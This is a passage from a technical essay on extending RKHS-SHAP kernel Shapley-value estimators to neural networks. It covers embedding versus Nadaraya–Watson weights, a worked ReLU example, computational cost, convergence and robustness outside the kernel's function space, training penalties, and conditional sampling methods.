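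Dividing by $|S|$ stops the weights from shrinking toward zero as more features become known. With an ordinary Gaussian kernel, a point one lengthscale away on a single feature has a similarity of 0.61, but a point one lengthscale away on each of 20 features has a similarity of 0.00005. Averaging the squared distance over the 20 features would keep the similarity at 0.61. A product kernel used for a network needs wider lengthscales to get a similar effect.

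In the journal version, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021) point out that their method is equivalent to a regression in which the hybrid outputs are the labels and the known features of the background points are the inputs. If the method keeps all the points, its estimate is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a standard technique that predicts a label by taking a weighted average of other points' labels, with nearer points weighted more. As the bandwidth $\sigma$ grows, the weights become equal and the method reduces to KernelSHAP.

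RKHS-SHAP's product version can also be interpreted as fitting a kernel ridge regression to the same hybrid outputs and taking its prediction at $x_S$. The two methods therefore differ only in the type of regression. Nadaraya–Watson weights depend on how similar each background point is to the explained input, while ridge regression also accounts for how similar the background points are to each other.

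In the earlier example, with background values 0 and 1 and an explained value of 0, the same Gaussian kernel gives the matching point a Nadaraya–Watson weight of 0.62. Adding a second background point with the value 1 reduces that weight to 0.45, because the distant value now counts twice. But with $n\lambda=0.1$, the matching point's embedding weight barely changes, from 0.869 to 0.867.

The Nadaraya–Watson approach requires choosing a bandwidth, $\sigma$. A small $\sigma$ makes the estimate noisy because it relies on a few close neighbours, while a large one biases the estimate by including points that are not very similar. Aas and colleagues chose $\sigma$ with a version of the Akaike information criterion, which balances closeness of fit against flexibility. Doing this separately for every coalition and every explained input is slow, so they also tried sharing one value among all coalitions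 of the same size, and fixing $\sigma$ at 0.1.

They tested the method on simulated data with three and ten features, using 2,000 training points at a time and explaining 1,000 predictions in total. The empirical method worked very well when only a few features were known. With more known features, it did worse than methods that fit a Gaussian distribution or a Gaussian copula. The copula keeps each feature's own distribution and models only the dependence between features as Gaussian. They therefore also tested a combination that used the empirical method for coalitions of up to three features and a fitted distribution for larger ones.

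*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) attributes this to the scarcity of background points that resemble the explained input on every known feature when many features are known. Including less similar points gives the average more data but weakens the dependence it is meant to capture. Embedding weights rely on the same background points, so the shortage affects them too. The study also notes that the Mahalanobis distance, on which $D_S$ is based, limits the empirical method to continuous features unless categories are encoded as numbers. A product kernel is more flexible because each categorical feature can have its own kernel.

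Chau and colleagues tested RKHS-SHAP on banana-shaped data against the Gaussian method from the 2019 paper by Aas and colleagues. That paper's empirical method would have been a more informative baseline. It assumes no particular distribution shape and performs well with one known feature, which is all that the banana data require. It also uses the same hybrids as RKHS-SHAP, so any difference in accuracy would have come from the weights. This comparison would also work for a neural network.

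### A worked example

One example is a network with one hidden unit, $f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-0.5)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The background points are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the input to explain is $(1,0)$. The weights come from a Gaussian kernel with lengthscale 1 and $n\lambda=0.1$.

The empty and full coalitions need no weights. The value $v(\varnothing)$ is the average output on the background data, $(0+1.5)/2=0.75$, and $v(\{1,2\})$ is the prediction itself, $f(1,0)=0.5$. The Shapley values therefore add up to $0.5-0.75=-0.25$.

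Suppose only feature 1 is known, with the value 1. Its similarity to the background values 0 and 1 is 0.607 and 1, so the weights solve

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0.607\\0.607&1.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_1\\w_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.607\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad w\approx(0.072,\;0.869).$$

The hybrids are $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, where the network outputs 0.5 and 1.5. The estimate is $0.072\times0.5+0.869\times1.5=1.340$.

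If only feature 2 is known, with the value 0, the weights swap places. The hybrids are $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, with outputs 0 and 0.5, so the estimate is $0.072\times0.5=0.036$. The Shapley value of feature 1 is then

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[(1.340-0.75)+(0.5-0.036)\big]=0.527,$$

and the same calculation for feature 2 gives $\phi_2=-0.777$.

The table compares this result with those from other weightings. The Nadaraya–Watson row uses the same Gaussian kernel as the embedding weights, without the rescaled distance of Aas and colleagues. The last row applies the embedding weights to the outputs at the two background points, as in RKHS-SHAP's version for general kernels.

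| Weights | Network outputs used | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Hybrid inputs | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.250 | −0.500 |
| Nadaraya–Watson | Hybrid inputs | 1.122 | 0.189 | 0.342 | −0.592 |
| Embedding | Hybrid inputs | 1.340 | 0.036 | 0.527 | −0.777 |
| Embedding | Background points | 1.304 | 0.108 | 0.473 | −0.723 |

The features are always equal in the background data, so learning that feature 1 is 1 suggests that feature 2 is also 1. Equal weights don't reflect this dependence, while the other weightings reflect it to different degrees. If the two background points were the only possible inputs and equally likely, the exact observational values would be $v(\{1\})=1.5$ and $v(\{2\})=0$, and the Shapley values would be 0.625 and −0.875.

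The embedding weights come closest to these values, but two points are weak evidence about which method is better, and the result depends heavily on the settings. With the rescaled distance and fixed bandwidth of 0.1 that Aas and colleagues used, the non-matching point would have a weight of about $e^{-100}$, and their method would return the exact values. The embedding weights would also approach the exact values as $\lambda$ approached zero.

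### Hybrid inputs or real ones

Most estimators of observational values belong to one of two groups, which *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls Monte Carlo and regression. Monte Carlo methods average the model's outputs over filled-in inputs. Regression methods fit a second model that predicts the first model's output from the known features alone. When applied to a network, the general version of RKHS-SHAP is a pure regression method that fits a separate kernel ridge regression to the pairs $(x_{j,S},f(x_j))$ for each coalition.

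This version therefore fits existing practice. The general argument for such methods, given in the comparative study, is that the conditional average minimises the expected squared error, so any flexible regression trained on squared error will approximate it. The argument does not require $f$ to come from a kernel method. Users of *shapr* can already supply their own regression method for this purpose, such as kernel ridge regression.

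The hybrid version estimates the same quantity but uses the outputs $f(x_S,x_{j,\bar S})$ as labels, with the known features fixed at the values being explained. The regression therefore only has to learn how the distribution of the absent features changes with the known ones. In the version that uses real points, the known features also vary from label to label, so the regression also has to learn how the network responds to them. If the network's output changes steeply with those features, smoothing across neighbouring points blurs that response.

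The last two rows of the table show the effect. When feature 2 is known to be 0, both versions give the point $(1,1)$ a weight of 0.072. The hybrid version sets the point's second feature to 0 and gets an output of 0.5, while the other version uses the output at $(1,1)$, which is 1.5. This accounts for the full difference between 0.036 and 0.108.

An advantage of real points is that they keep the network's inputs near its training data. Frye and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can alter a network's interventional explanations while leaving nearly all of its predictions on real data unchanged. An estimate that uses only real points cannot change if the network's outputs at those points stay the same. The hybrid version still can, because an implausible hybrid can have substantial weight when the kernel is wide or the data are sparse.

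Tuning is also easier with real points. One can hold out some background points, predict the network's outputs on those points from the known features, and pick the lengthscale and ridge penalty with the lowest error. For a given coalition, the labels are the same for every explained input, whereas in the hybrid version they change with each input, so proper tuning must be repeated for each one, as Aas and colleagues found with their bandwidth.

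The hybrid version is probably better when the known features affect the output strongly and sharply, and the real-point version when the features are so dependent that most hybrids are unrealistic. Only experiments on networks could show which problem matters more in practice.

### Weights that do not sum to one

Embedding weights are not probabilities, so the coalition value for a classifier that outputs probabilities can fall below 0 or above 1. Nadaraya–Watson weights keep the value between 0 and 1.

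Adding a constant to a network's outputs can also introduce errors. Adding 10 to every output raises every coalition's true value by 10 and leaves the Shapley values unchanged. But if a coalition's weights add up to 0.94, its estimated value rises by only 9.4. In the worked example, these errors cancel because the weights have the same total for both features.

They do not cancel for the input $(3,0)$, whose first feature is far from the background data. The weights for feature 1 are about −0.083 and 0.169, which add up to 0.086, while those for feature 2 still add up to 0.941. Adding 10 to the network's output lowers the Shapley value of feature 1 by about 4.3 and raises that of feature 2 by the same amount. The error would be much larger for a network that predicts house prices in dollars, because its average output would be in the hundreds of thousands.

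A simple correction is to subtract the average output before applying the weights and add it back afterwards:

$$\hat v(S)=v(\varnothing)+\sum_{j=1}^n w_j\big(f_j-v(\varnothing)\big),$$

where $f_j$ is the network's output at the $j$-th hybrid or background point. Constants then pass through unchanged. If the known features are unlike anything in the background data, the weights shrink towards zero and the estimate returns to the average output, which is a sensible default. In the worked example, the correction changes both coalition values but neither Shapley value.

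Rescaling the weights to sum to one would also handle constants, but it becomes unstable when the original total is small. For the first feature of $(3,0)$, rescaling would turn weights of −0.083 and 0.169 into −0.97 and 1.97.

### How many times the network has to run

Suppose there are $n$ background points, $m$ inputs to explain and $C$ coalitions besides the empty and full ones. Every version runs the network on the background points and the explained inputs, for a total of $n+m$ runs. Versions that use hybrids also run it once for each combination of coalition, explained input and background point.

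| Estimate | Network runs | With $n=1{,}000$, $m=100$, $C=2{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, equal weights | $nmC+n+m$ | About 200 million |
| Embedding weights, hybrid inputs | $nmC+n+m$ | About 200 million |
| Embedding weights, background points | $n+m$ | 1,100 |

At 10,000 runs a second, 200 million runs take more than five hours, and 1,100 take about a tenth of a second. (The worked example is too small to show this. Both versions need the network's output at the same three inputs.)

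The hybrid version keeps only one of RKHS-SHAP's two speed advantages. It still avoids fitting and sampling conditional distributions, but without a kernel expansion it cannot average over the absent features once and reuse the result.

The one-unit network shows why averaging first does not work. Suppose feature 2 is known to be 0 and feature 1 is absent. The average of feature 1 over the background data is 0.5, and the network's output at $(0.5,0)$ is 0. But its outputs at the two hybrids are 0 and 0.5, which average to 0.25. The sum inside the ReLU splits into a known part and an absent part, but the ReLU's output does not. In a larger network, one could compute the two parts of the first layer's sums separately and reuse them, but every later layer would still have to run for each hybrid.

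Extending RKHS-SHAP to networks therefore adds nothing for interventional values. The weights are equal, the hybrids are the same as KernelSHAP's, and without the kernel expansion the amount of computation is also the same. Any benefit must come from observational values.

The hybrid version can save runs by skipping points with small weights, as the empirical method does. Because embedding weights can be negative, the ranking should use their absolute values. The error is at most the sum of the absolute values of the skipped weights times the largest absolute output at the skipped points. Skipping points saves few runs when many moderate weights matter.

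The version that uses real points avoids the problem because the number of network runs does not depend on the number of coalitions. It still has to solve one linear system per coalition. With 1,000 background points and 2,000 coalitions, solving all of them takes somewhat under $10^{12}$ arithmetic operations, which an ordinary computer can handle. Larger background samples would need the same approximations that RKHS-SHAP uses for kernel models.

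### Reusing the weights for several networks

With real points, the Shapley values are a fixed linear combination of network outputs. In the worked example, for any network at all,

$$\phi_1=0.5\,f(1,0)+0.149\,f(1,1)-0.649\,f(0,0).$$

Once these coefficients are known, explaining another network on the same data takes only $n+m$ runs and a matrix multiplication. One could follow the attributions at every stage of a network's training, or compute them for all of a classifier's classes at once, without solving the linear systems again. KernelSHAP would have to re-evaluate all the hybrids for each new version of the network.

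The same linearity could help measure uncertainty. *Explaining the Uncertain* calculates the covariance of two coalition values by applying their weights to the covariance matrix of a Gaussian process's outputs. For an ensemble of networks trained from different random starting points, the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs at the background points could replace that matrix. Each Shapley value would then have a mean and a variance across the ensemble, but its distribution would not necessarily be Gaussian.

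## What is lost when the model lies outside the kernel's function space?

Anyone can apply embedding weights to a neural network's outputs, but the theory behind RKHS-SHAP assumes that the model belongs to the RKHS of the chosen kernel, and most networks do not. For such a network, a coalition's value still exists because it is an average of outputs, and the representer still exists because it does not depend on the model. But the network has no inner product with the representer and no finite RKHS norm. This affects, to different degrees, the convergence of the estimates, the robustness guarantee, and a training penalty that Chau and colleagues built from the same representers.

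### Why networks fall outside common kernel spaces

Functions in an RKHS inherit the smoothness of the kernel. If the kernel is differentiable, the reproducing property gives $f'(x)=\langle f,\partial_x k(x,\cdot)\rangle$, and the same argument applies to each higher derivative of the kernel. The Gaussian kernel is infinitely differentiable, so every function in its RKHS is too. A ReLU unit, $\max(0,\,w\cdot x+b)$, has a kink where $w\cdot x+b=0$, so it cannot belong to this space if the kink crosses the region of interest. Smooth activations such as tanh don't solve the problem, because functions in the Gaussian RKHS have power series that converge everywhere, while the series for tanh around zero diverges beyond $\pi/2$.

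Rougher kernels allow rougher functions, but only up to a point. A Sobolev space of order $r$ contains the functions whose derivatives up to order $r$ are square-integrable, and the definition extends to fractional orders. Kanagawa, Sriperumbudur and Fukumizu (2016) note in *Convergence guarantees for kernel-based quadrature rules in misspecified settings* that such a space on $d$ features is an RKHS, with a Matérn kernel, when $r>d/2$. A function with a ReLU kink belongs only to Sobolev spaces of order below 3/2, so a Sobolev RKHS can contain it when there are one or two features, but not when there are three or more.

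*Privacy-preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) proves that any finite network with one input feature and an activation function of bounded slope belongs to the RKHS of $\exp(-\beta|x-x'|)$ on an interval. But RKHS-SHAP's fast version needs a product kernel, and functions in the RKHS of a product of these kernels must also have square-integrable mixed derivatives. The network from the previous section, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-0.5)$, does not have them. If we round off its kink over a strip of width $\varepsilon$, the mixed derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1\partial x_2$ is about $1/\varepsilon$ on the strip, and its square integrates to about $1/\varepsilon$. The norm therefore becomes infinite as the strip narrows to a true kink.

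Even a kernel built from ReLU units generally excludes a single ReLU unit. Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, considers functions of the form

$$f(x)=\int \varphi_v(x)\,p(v)\,d\tau(v),$$

where $\varphi_v$ is a ReLU unit with normalised weights $v$, and $\tau$ is a uniform distribution over those weights. If the squared norm of $f$ is the smallest possible $\int p^2\,d\tau$, the functions with finite norm form an RKHS. If the norm is the smallest possible $\int|p|\,d\tau$, and $p$ may concentrate on single points, they form a larger space known as the Barron space. To represent one unit, $p$ has to concentrate on one value of $v$. Spreading it over a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the weights gives a height of $1/\varepsilon$. The integral of $|p|$ is then 1 for every $\varepsilon$, but the integral of $p^2$ is $1/\varepsilon$, which grows without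 limit.

Liu, Mao and Xu (2025), in *Integral Representations of Sobolev Spaces via ReLU$^k$ Activation Function*, identify this RKHS as the Sobolev space of order $(d+3)/2$, which is 6.5 for ten features. Bach gives a matching sufficient condition, which for ten features is met when derivatives up to the seventh order are bounded.

A function in the RKHS can still approximate a network closely, but that function's norm may be very large. In Bach's bound for functions with limited slope, halving the approximation error multiplies the norm by about $2^{(d+1)/2}$ for $d$ features, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The multiplier is about 45 for ten features and 46,000 for thirty.

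One can always design a kernel for a particular network $f$, because adding $f(x)f(x')$ to any kernel produces an RKHS that contains $f$ with norm at most 1. But the added part of the mean embedding is $f$ times the average of $f$, so computing it requires the same average that the embedding was meant to be used to compute. Tangent kernels are a less circular way to derive a kernel from a network.

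### Convergence of the estimates

Interventional values are unaffected. Their weights are all $1/n$, so if the background points are independent draws, the law of large numbers applies, and the error shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ for any network whose outputs have finite variance.

Observational values involve two membership conditions. The first is that the conditional embedding, as a function of the known features, lies in the assumed function space. Recent theory has relaxed this condition. *Sobolev Norm Learning Rates for Conditional Mean Embeddings* (2021) derives convergence rates for embeddings outside the assumed space but leaves open whether those rates are optimal. *Optimal Learning Rates for Regularized Conditional Mean Embedding* (Li, Mollenhauer and colleagues, 2022) allows the embedding to lie in a space between the RKHS and the space of square-integrable functions, and proves matching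 upper and lower bounds.

The second condition is that the function being averaged belongs to the RKHS of the absent features. The work on conditional embeddings keeps this condition, so it does not cover a ReLU network with a smooth kernel. The closest results come from kernel quadrature, which approximates an integral by a weighted sum of function values. Kanagawa and colleagues prove a convergence rate for functions outside the RKHS, whatever method produced the weights. Their theorem uses three numbers:

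- $b$ measures accuracy inside the RKHS, where the worst-case error for functions of norm 1 shrinks as $n^{-b}$.
- $c$ measures how evenly the weights are spread. The sum of their squares shrinks as $n^{-2c}$, with $c$ at most 1/2.
- $\theta$ measures the smoothness of the function relative to the RKHS. At $\theta=1$ the function belongs to the RKHS, and as $\theta$ approaches 0 the allowed functions approach all square-integrable ones.

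The expected error is then of order

$$n^{-\theta b+(1/2-c)(1-\theta)}.$$

The proof replaces the rough function $g$ with a smoother one, $h$, inside the RKHS. The error on $h$ is at most the embedding error times the norm of $h$, and the size of the weights limits the contribution of $g-h$. A smoother $h$ has a smaller norm but fits $g$ less well, and the theorem balances the two. In simulations with one input, the errors followed the predicted rates for functions at three levels of smoothness. A follow-up, *Convergence Analysis of Deterministic Kernel-Based Quadrature Rules in Misspecified Settings* (2017), gives similar rates for deterministic quadrature points, and these rates depend on the ratio of the true smoothness to the assumed one.

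The theorem does not mention conditional distributions, but its proof works for them. For the hybrid version of the estimator, $g$ is the network with the known features held fixed, and the sample points are the absent features of the background data. The theorem requires the conditional distribution to have a bounded density relative to the marginal one, which fails if one continuous feature determines another. For a kernel with $k(x,x)=1$, a short calculation shows that the embedding weights satisfy

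$$\sum_j w_j^2\le\frac{1}{4n\lambda}.$$

The early analysis reported by Muandet and colleagues gives an embedding error of order $n^{-1/4}$ when $\lambda=n^{-1/2}$, so $b=1/4$. The bound on the weights guarantees $c=1/4$. With these values, the error is of order $n^{1/4-\theta/2}$, which shrinks only if $\theta$ is above 1/2. If the weights are spread as evenly as possible, $c=1/2$ and the error shrinks as $n^{-\theta/4}$ for any positive $\theta$. A rough network therefore slows convergence, and the theorem may not guarantee convergence if a few background points have most of the weight.

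For a ReLU network and a Gaussian kernel, the theorem gives no rate, because the functions it allows are infinitely differentiable for every positive $\theta$. Convergence is still possible. On a bounded region, the Gaussian RKHS contains a function $h$ within any chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of a continuous network, so the error is at most

$$\varepsilon\Big(1+\sum_j|w_j|\Big)+\|h\|\times(\text{embedding error}).$$

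If the sum of absolute weights stays bounded, we can make both terms small by choosing $\varepsilon$ first and then increasing $n$. Nadaraya–Watson weights are positive and sum to one, so they never inflate the first term. Embedding weights can have opposite signs, and the general bound on their absolute sum, $1/(2\sqrt\lambda)$, grows as $\lambda$ shrinks.

The version that uses real background points is simpler to justify. It is an ordinary ridge regression on the network's outputs, so the network need not belong to any RKHS. Only the conditional average, as a function of the known features, has to be reasonably smooth. Even this condition is flexible, because kernel ridge regression can reach the optimal rate even when the functions in the RKHS are smoother than the target by half the number of inputs, according to *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig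 and colleagues, 2025).

Averaging also tends to remove kinks. Suppose $x_2$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of $x_1$. The average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-0.5)$ given $x_1$ is $(x_1+0.5)^2/2$ for $x_1$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, and this curve joins the straight pieces on either side without a kink.

The hybrid version fits a new regression for each explained input and uses it only at that input. Standard regression theory usually bounds the average error over many inputs, which does not guarantee a small error at any particular one. The real-point version fits one function per coalition for all explained inputs, so a bound on the average error is more useful there.

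Shapley estimates for networks therefore remain consistent under reasonable conditions, but the guarantee that covers many models at once is lost. For a model in the RKHS, the error of a coalition value is at most $\|f\|$ times the error of the estimated representer, so one accurate embedding works for every model of moderate norm, including models chosen after seeing the data. Outside the RKHS, the convergence rate depends on the particular network and its conditional averages, whose smoothness is usually unknown.

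### Robustness to small changes in the input

An explanation is hard to trust if it changes sharply between two almost identical inputs. Chau and colleagues cite earlier tests in which Shapley explanations of neural networks did this even though the predictions were similar. For kernel models, they prove a limit on such changes. Each Shapley value is an inner product of $f$ with a representer $\phi_{x,i}$, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

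$$|\phi_{x,i}(f)-\phi_{x',i}(f)|^2\le\|f\|^2\,\|\phi_{x,i}-\phi_{x',i}\|^2.$$

Their Theorem 6 bounds the second factor for product kernels with bounded factors. Suppose each feature's squared change is at most $\delta$. For a Gaussian kernel with lengthscale $\sigma$, the squared difference between the representers is at most

$$4\big(1-e^{-d\delta/2\sigma^2}\big)\quad\text{(interventional)},\qquad 8M\big(1-e^{-d\delta/2\sigma^2}\big)\quad\text{(observational)},$$

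where $M$ is the largest squared norm of the conditional embeddings across coalitions.

With 100 features, each with a squared change of 0.01, and $\sigma=1$, the interventional bound is $4(1-e^{-0.5})\approx1.57$. Its square root is about 1.25, so a Shapley value can change by at most about 1.25 times $\|f\|$. For a network outside the RKHS, the norm is infinite and so is the bound, which means the theorem gives no information about whether the network's explanations are stable.

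The theorem has limitations for kernel models too. The proof assumes that the squared norm of a difference is at most the sum of the two squared norms, which is not true in general. The assumption holds for interventional values with a Gaussian kernel, so the figure of 1.57 is correct, but other cases may need a larger constant. The observational bound also requires every conditional embedding to belong to its RKHS. As noted earlier, this fails for a Gaussian kernel when the features are independent, which makes $M$ infinite even though the observational values equal the interventional ones and are perfectly robust.

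A Lipschitz constant can replace the RKHS norm. This is a number $L$ such that $|f(z)-f(z')|\le L\|z-z'\|$ for all inputs, and every finite ReLU network has one. When we compute interventional values for $x$ and $x'$, the hybrids use the same absent features and differ only on $S$. Each coalition's value therefore changes by at most $L\|x-x'\|$. A marginal contribution is a difference between two coalition values, so

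$$|\phi_{x,i}(f)-\phi_{x',i}(f)|\le 2L\|x-x'\|.$$

In the example with 100 features, the inputs are at most 1 apart, which gives a bound of $2L$. Small coalitions change less, and accounting for their size reduces the bound to about $1.33L$. For a function in the Gaussian RKHS with $\sigma=1$, $L$ is never larger than $\|f\|$. The Lipschitz bound is therefore at worst slightly looser than the one in Theorem 6, and much tighter when the function has a large norm but gentle slopes. However, a good value of $L$ is hard to find. The product of the largest singular values of a ReLU network's weight matrices is a valid upper limit on $L$, but it can be far too large for deep networks.

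Observational values need one more condition, because changing the known features also changes the distribution of the absent ones. Suppose this distribution shifts by at most $\kappa\|x_S-x'_S\|$ in Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The bound then becomes $2L(1+\kappa)\|x-x'\|$. The constant $\kappa$ depends on the data and can be very large if a small change in one feature separates two distinct groups.

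The estimator can also smooth out real instability in an explanation. With real background points, each estimated coalition value comes from a ridge regression fit whose RKHS norm is at most the root-mean-square network output divided by $2\sqrt\lambda$. For a root-mean-square output of 1 and $\lambda=0.01$, the norm is at most 5, however irregular the network is. The full coalition is an exception if the method uses the network's exact prediction for it. A stable estimate is therefore weak evidence that the underlying Shapley values are stable.

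### Penalising a feature's influence during training

The representers do not depend on the model, so one can compute them before training and use them to shape what the model learns. To limit the influence of a feature $A$, Chau and colleagues add a penalty, the Shapley regulariser, to the usual objective of prediction loss plus RKHS norm. The penalty is the mean squared Shapley value of $A$ over the training points, multiplied by a constant $\lambda_S$. For a kernel model, each Shapley value is linear in the coefficients $\alpha$, so the penalty is quadratic in $\alpha$ and, with squared loss, the solution still has a closed form.

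They tested the regulariser on 3,000 simulated points with five normally distributed features. The fourth and fifth had a correlation of 0.9, and the others were independent. The label was a weighted sum of the features with weights 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, so the fifth was the most important.

In the first experiment, the fifth feature became noisy at test time, as it might if measured with a worse instrument. Without a penalty, the error rose quickly with the noise. Penalising the feature's interventional value made the error less sensitive to noise but increased it on clean data. The experiment lacks the obvious baseline of dropping the feature. A linear model could then use the fourth feature as a substitute, with a typical error of about 4.4 at every noise level. A perfect linear fit to all five features would have no error on clean data and an error of 15 at the highest noise level. The penalty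 is useful if it offers a better compromise than these two linear models.

The second experiment treated the fifth feature as a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex. Penalising its interventional value reduced its direct influence, but the model could still use the same information through the correlated fourth feature. Penalising its observational value reduced the observational values of both features. This supports using observational values when indirect influence matters. But the experiment measured fairness with the same kind of Shapley values that it penalised, so it does not show whether the model's decisions became fairer by another standard.

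The same penalty can work for a neural network. With real background points, the Shapley values of feature $A$ are fixed linear combinations of outputs, $\phi_{x_i,A}(f)=\sum_j C_{ij}f(x_j)$. The penalty is therefore

$$\frac{\lambda_S}{n}\|C\mathbf{f}\|^2,$$

where $\mathbf{f}$ lists the network's outputs on the training data. One would compute $C$ once, then use ordinary backpropagation to adjust the network. In the earlier worked example, feature 1 had a positive value, with positive coefficients on the outputs at $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and a negative one on the output at $(0,0)$. To reduce its square, training would push the first two outputs down and the third up.

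This would not preserve the closed-form solution, because the outputs are nonlinear in the network's parameters. Ordinary weight decay would have to replace the RKHS norm. The penalty squares a sum over all the data, so squaring an estimate of that sum from one small random batch would overestimate the penalty on average. Multiplying estimates from two independent batches avoids this bias. For 10,000 training points, $C$ has 100 million entries, so larger datasets would need an approximation or a smaller background sample.

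The observational version seems more promising than the interventional one. Frye and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, described earlier, suggests that a network can satisfy an interventional penalty mostly by changing its outputs on unrealistic hybrids. The observational version uses real background points, so the network can satisfy the penalty only by changing its outputs on the data. The network could still satisfy it through errors in the estimated weights, so one should check the result with a different estimator.

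Neither experiment by Chau and colleagues used a neural network. The kernel actor-critic by Li and colleagues uses RKHS-SHAP attributions during training, but they come from a critic that is still learning. The critic must therefore learn faster than the actor so that the attributions are stable enough to guide the actor. The matrix $C$ would avoid this complication because it stays fixed.

Another approach is to design a network that calculates its own Shapley values. In *Shapley Explanation Networks*, Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021) build networks from small modules that usually take two to four features each. A module with two features needs only four evaluations to compute its exact Shapley values. A shallow network adds the modules' outputs, and because Shapley values are additive, adding the modules' attributions gives exact Shapley values for the whole network. The deep version feeds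 the attributions from one layer into the next. Its final attributions still add up to the prediction but are no longer exact Shapley values.

Since the attributions are part of the forward pass, training can penalise them directly. On a breast-cancer dataset, a penalty that favours sparse explanations increased the share of zero attributions from 21% to 84%, with accuracy unchanged at 96.0%. However, these networks need roughly four times as much computation as ordinary ones with a similar number of parameters. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, the deep version reached 82.1% accuracy, slightly above the 80.0% of a comparable convolutional network but far below the 99.7% of the best model at the time.

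The two approaches also handle absent features differently. Wang and colleagues replace each absent feature with a single reference value. This is equivalent to an interventional value with one background point, so their method ignores dependence between features. A penalty based on embedding weights would account for dependence and work with any architecture, but its Shapley values would be estimates.

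### Banach spaces as an alternative

A single ReLU unit can fall outside an RKHS but inside the Barron space, so one option is to give up the inner product. A reproducing kernel Banach space is a complete normed space of functions in which evaluation at any point is a bounded operation, and it need not have an inner product. The Barron space is an example because, with Bach's normalisation, $|f(x)|\le\sqrt2\,\gamma(f)$ for inputs in a ball of fixed radius $R$, where $\gamma(f)$ is the Barron norm. A network with one hidden layer and output weights $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_m$ has a Barron norm of at most $\sum_j|\eta_j|$, which is always finite.

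The Barron space is large enough to be useful. According to *Shallow ReLU$^s$ Networks in $L^p$-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (2026), it contains exactly the functions that shallow ReLU networks can learn without an exponential dependence on the number of features. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) shows that a closely related norm is finite for every function whose derivatives up to order $d+1$ are integrable. Deep networks need other spaces because a second hidden layer can produce functions outside the Barron space.

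Averaging is a bounded linear operation on the Barron space, so each distribution still has an embedding. The embedding no longer belongs to the same space as the model. It belongs to the dual space, which consists of the bounded linear operations on the original space. We can write it as a function of a unit's weights:

$$m_P(v)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}[\varphi_v(X)],\qquad \mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}[f(X)]=\sum_j\eta_j\,m_P(v_j).$$

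The embedding thus records the average activation of every possible hidden unit, and a network's average output combines the entries for its own units. A substitute for Cauchy–Schwarz follows directly:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\big|\le\gamma(f)\,\sup_v|m_P(v)-m_Q(v)|.$$

This restores a robustness guarantee with a finite norm. Each normalised unit has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/R$, so interventional Shapley values change by at most $2\gamma(f)\|x-x'\|/R$. This bound is a special case of the earlier Lipschitz bound, in which the weights give an upper limit on $L$.

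Fitting a model in the Barron space is much harder than kernel ridge regression. In an RKHS, the representer theorem identifies the $n$ functions that the solution combines. Bach proves that $n$ units are also enough here, but they are not known in advance. Finding the best unit to add is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist, and no matrix formula like $(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y$ can replace the search. Known and absent features also remain mixed inside each ReLU unit, so using this space does not recover RKHS-SHAP's speed.

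One could estimate a conditional embedding without such a search by keeping an ordinary kernel on the known features and using its ridge weights to estimate each unit's average activation. The estimation error for a network would then be at most $\gamma(f)$ times the largest error for any single unit. A proof that this largest error shrinks as the background sample grows would give a guarantee for all networks with one hidden layer and a bounded norm, similar to the one RKHS-SHAP has for kernel models.

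## Which methods already estimate conditional averages for any model?

RKHS-SHAP's weights are useful for neural networks only if they compare well with the Monte Carlo and regression methods that already estimate observational Shapley values for any model.

### Sampling the absent features

The simplest way to get a conditional distribution is to assume its shape. The Gaussian method of Aas and colleagues treats all the features as jointly Gaussian. The absent features given the known ones are then Gaussian too, with mean and covariance

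$$\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S),\qquad \Sigma_{\bar S\bar S}-\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{S\bar S}.$$

The Gaussian method estimates the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ once, then uses the same formula to get the conditional distribution for every coalition. For example, if two features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and the first equals 2, then the second has a conditional mean of 1.8 and a conditional variance of 0.19. The method then samples from this distribution. The copula version uses ranks to convert each feature to a Gaussian scale, samples on that scale, and converts the results back.

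Conditional inference trees make no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution. The method handles categorical features but needs a new tree for each coalition. Each tree splits the background data by the known features, and the method then samples the absent features from the background points in the same leaf as the explained input. The estimate is another weighted sum of outputs at hybrid inputs, with zero weight for every point outside the leaf.

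Frye and colleagues trained one model for all coalitions. They began with a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder $q(z|x)$ maps an input to a distribution over short codes $z$, and a decoder $p(x|z)$ maps codes back to inputs. They added a masked encoder, $r(z|x_S)$, which receives only the known features. The absent ones are set to −1, a value that never occurs in their data. Training maximises

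$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,r(z|x_S)\big),$$

plus a term that keeps the codes close to a standard distribution. The logarithm rewards accurate reconstruction, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, penalises differences between the codes from the two encoders. To fill in the absent features, one samples a code from the masked encoder and decodes it.

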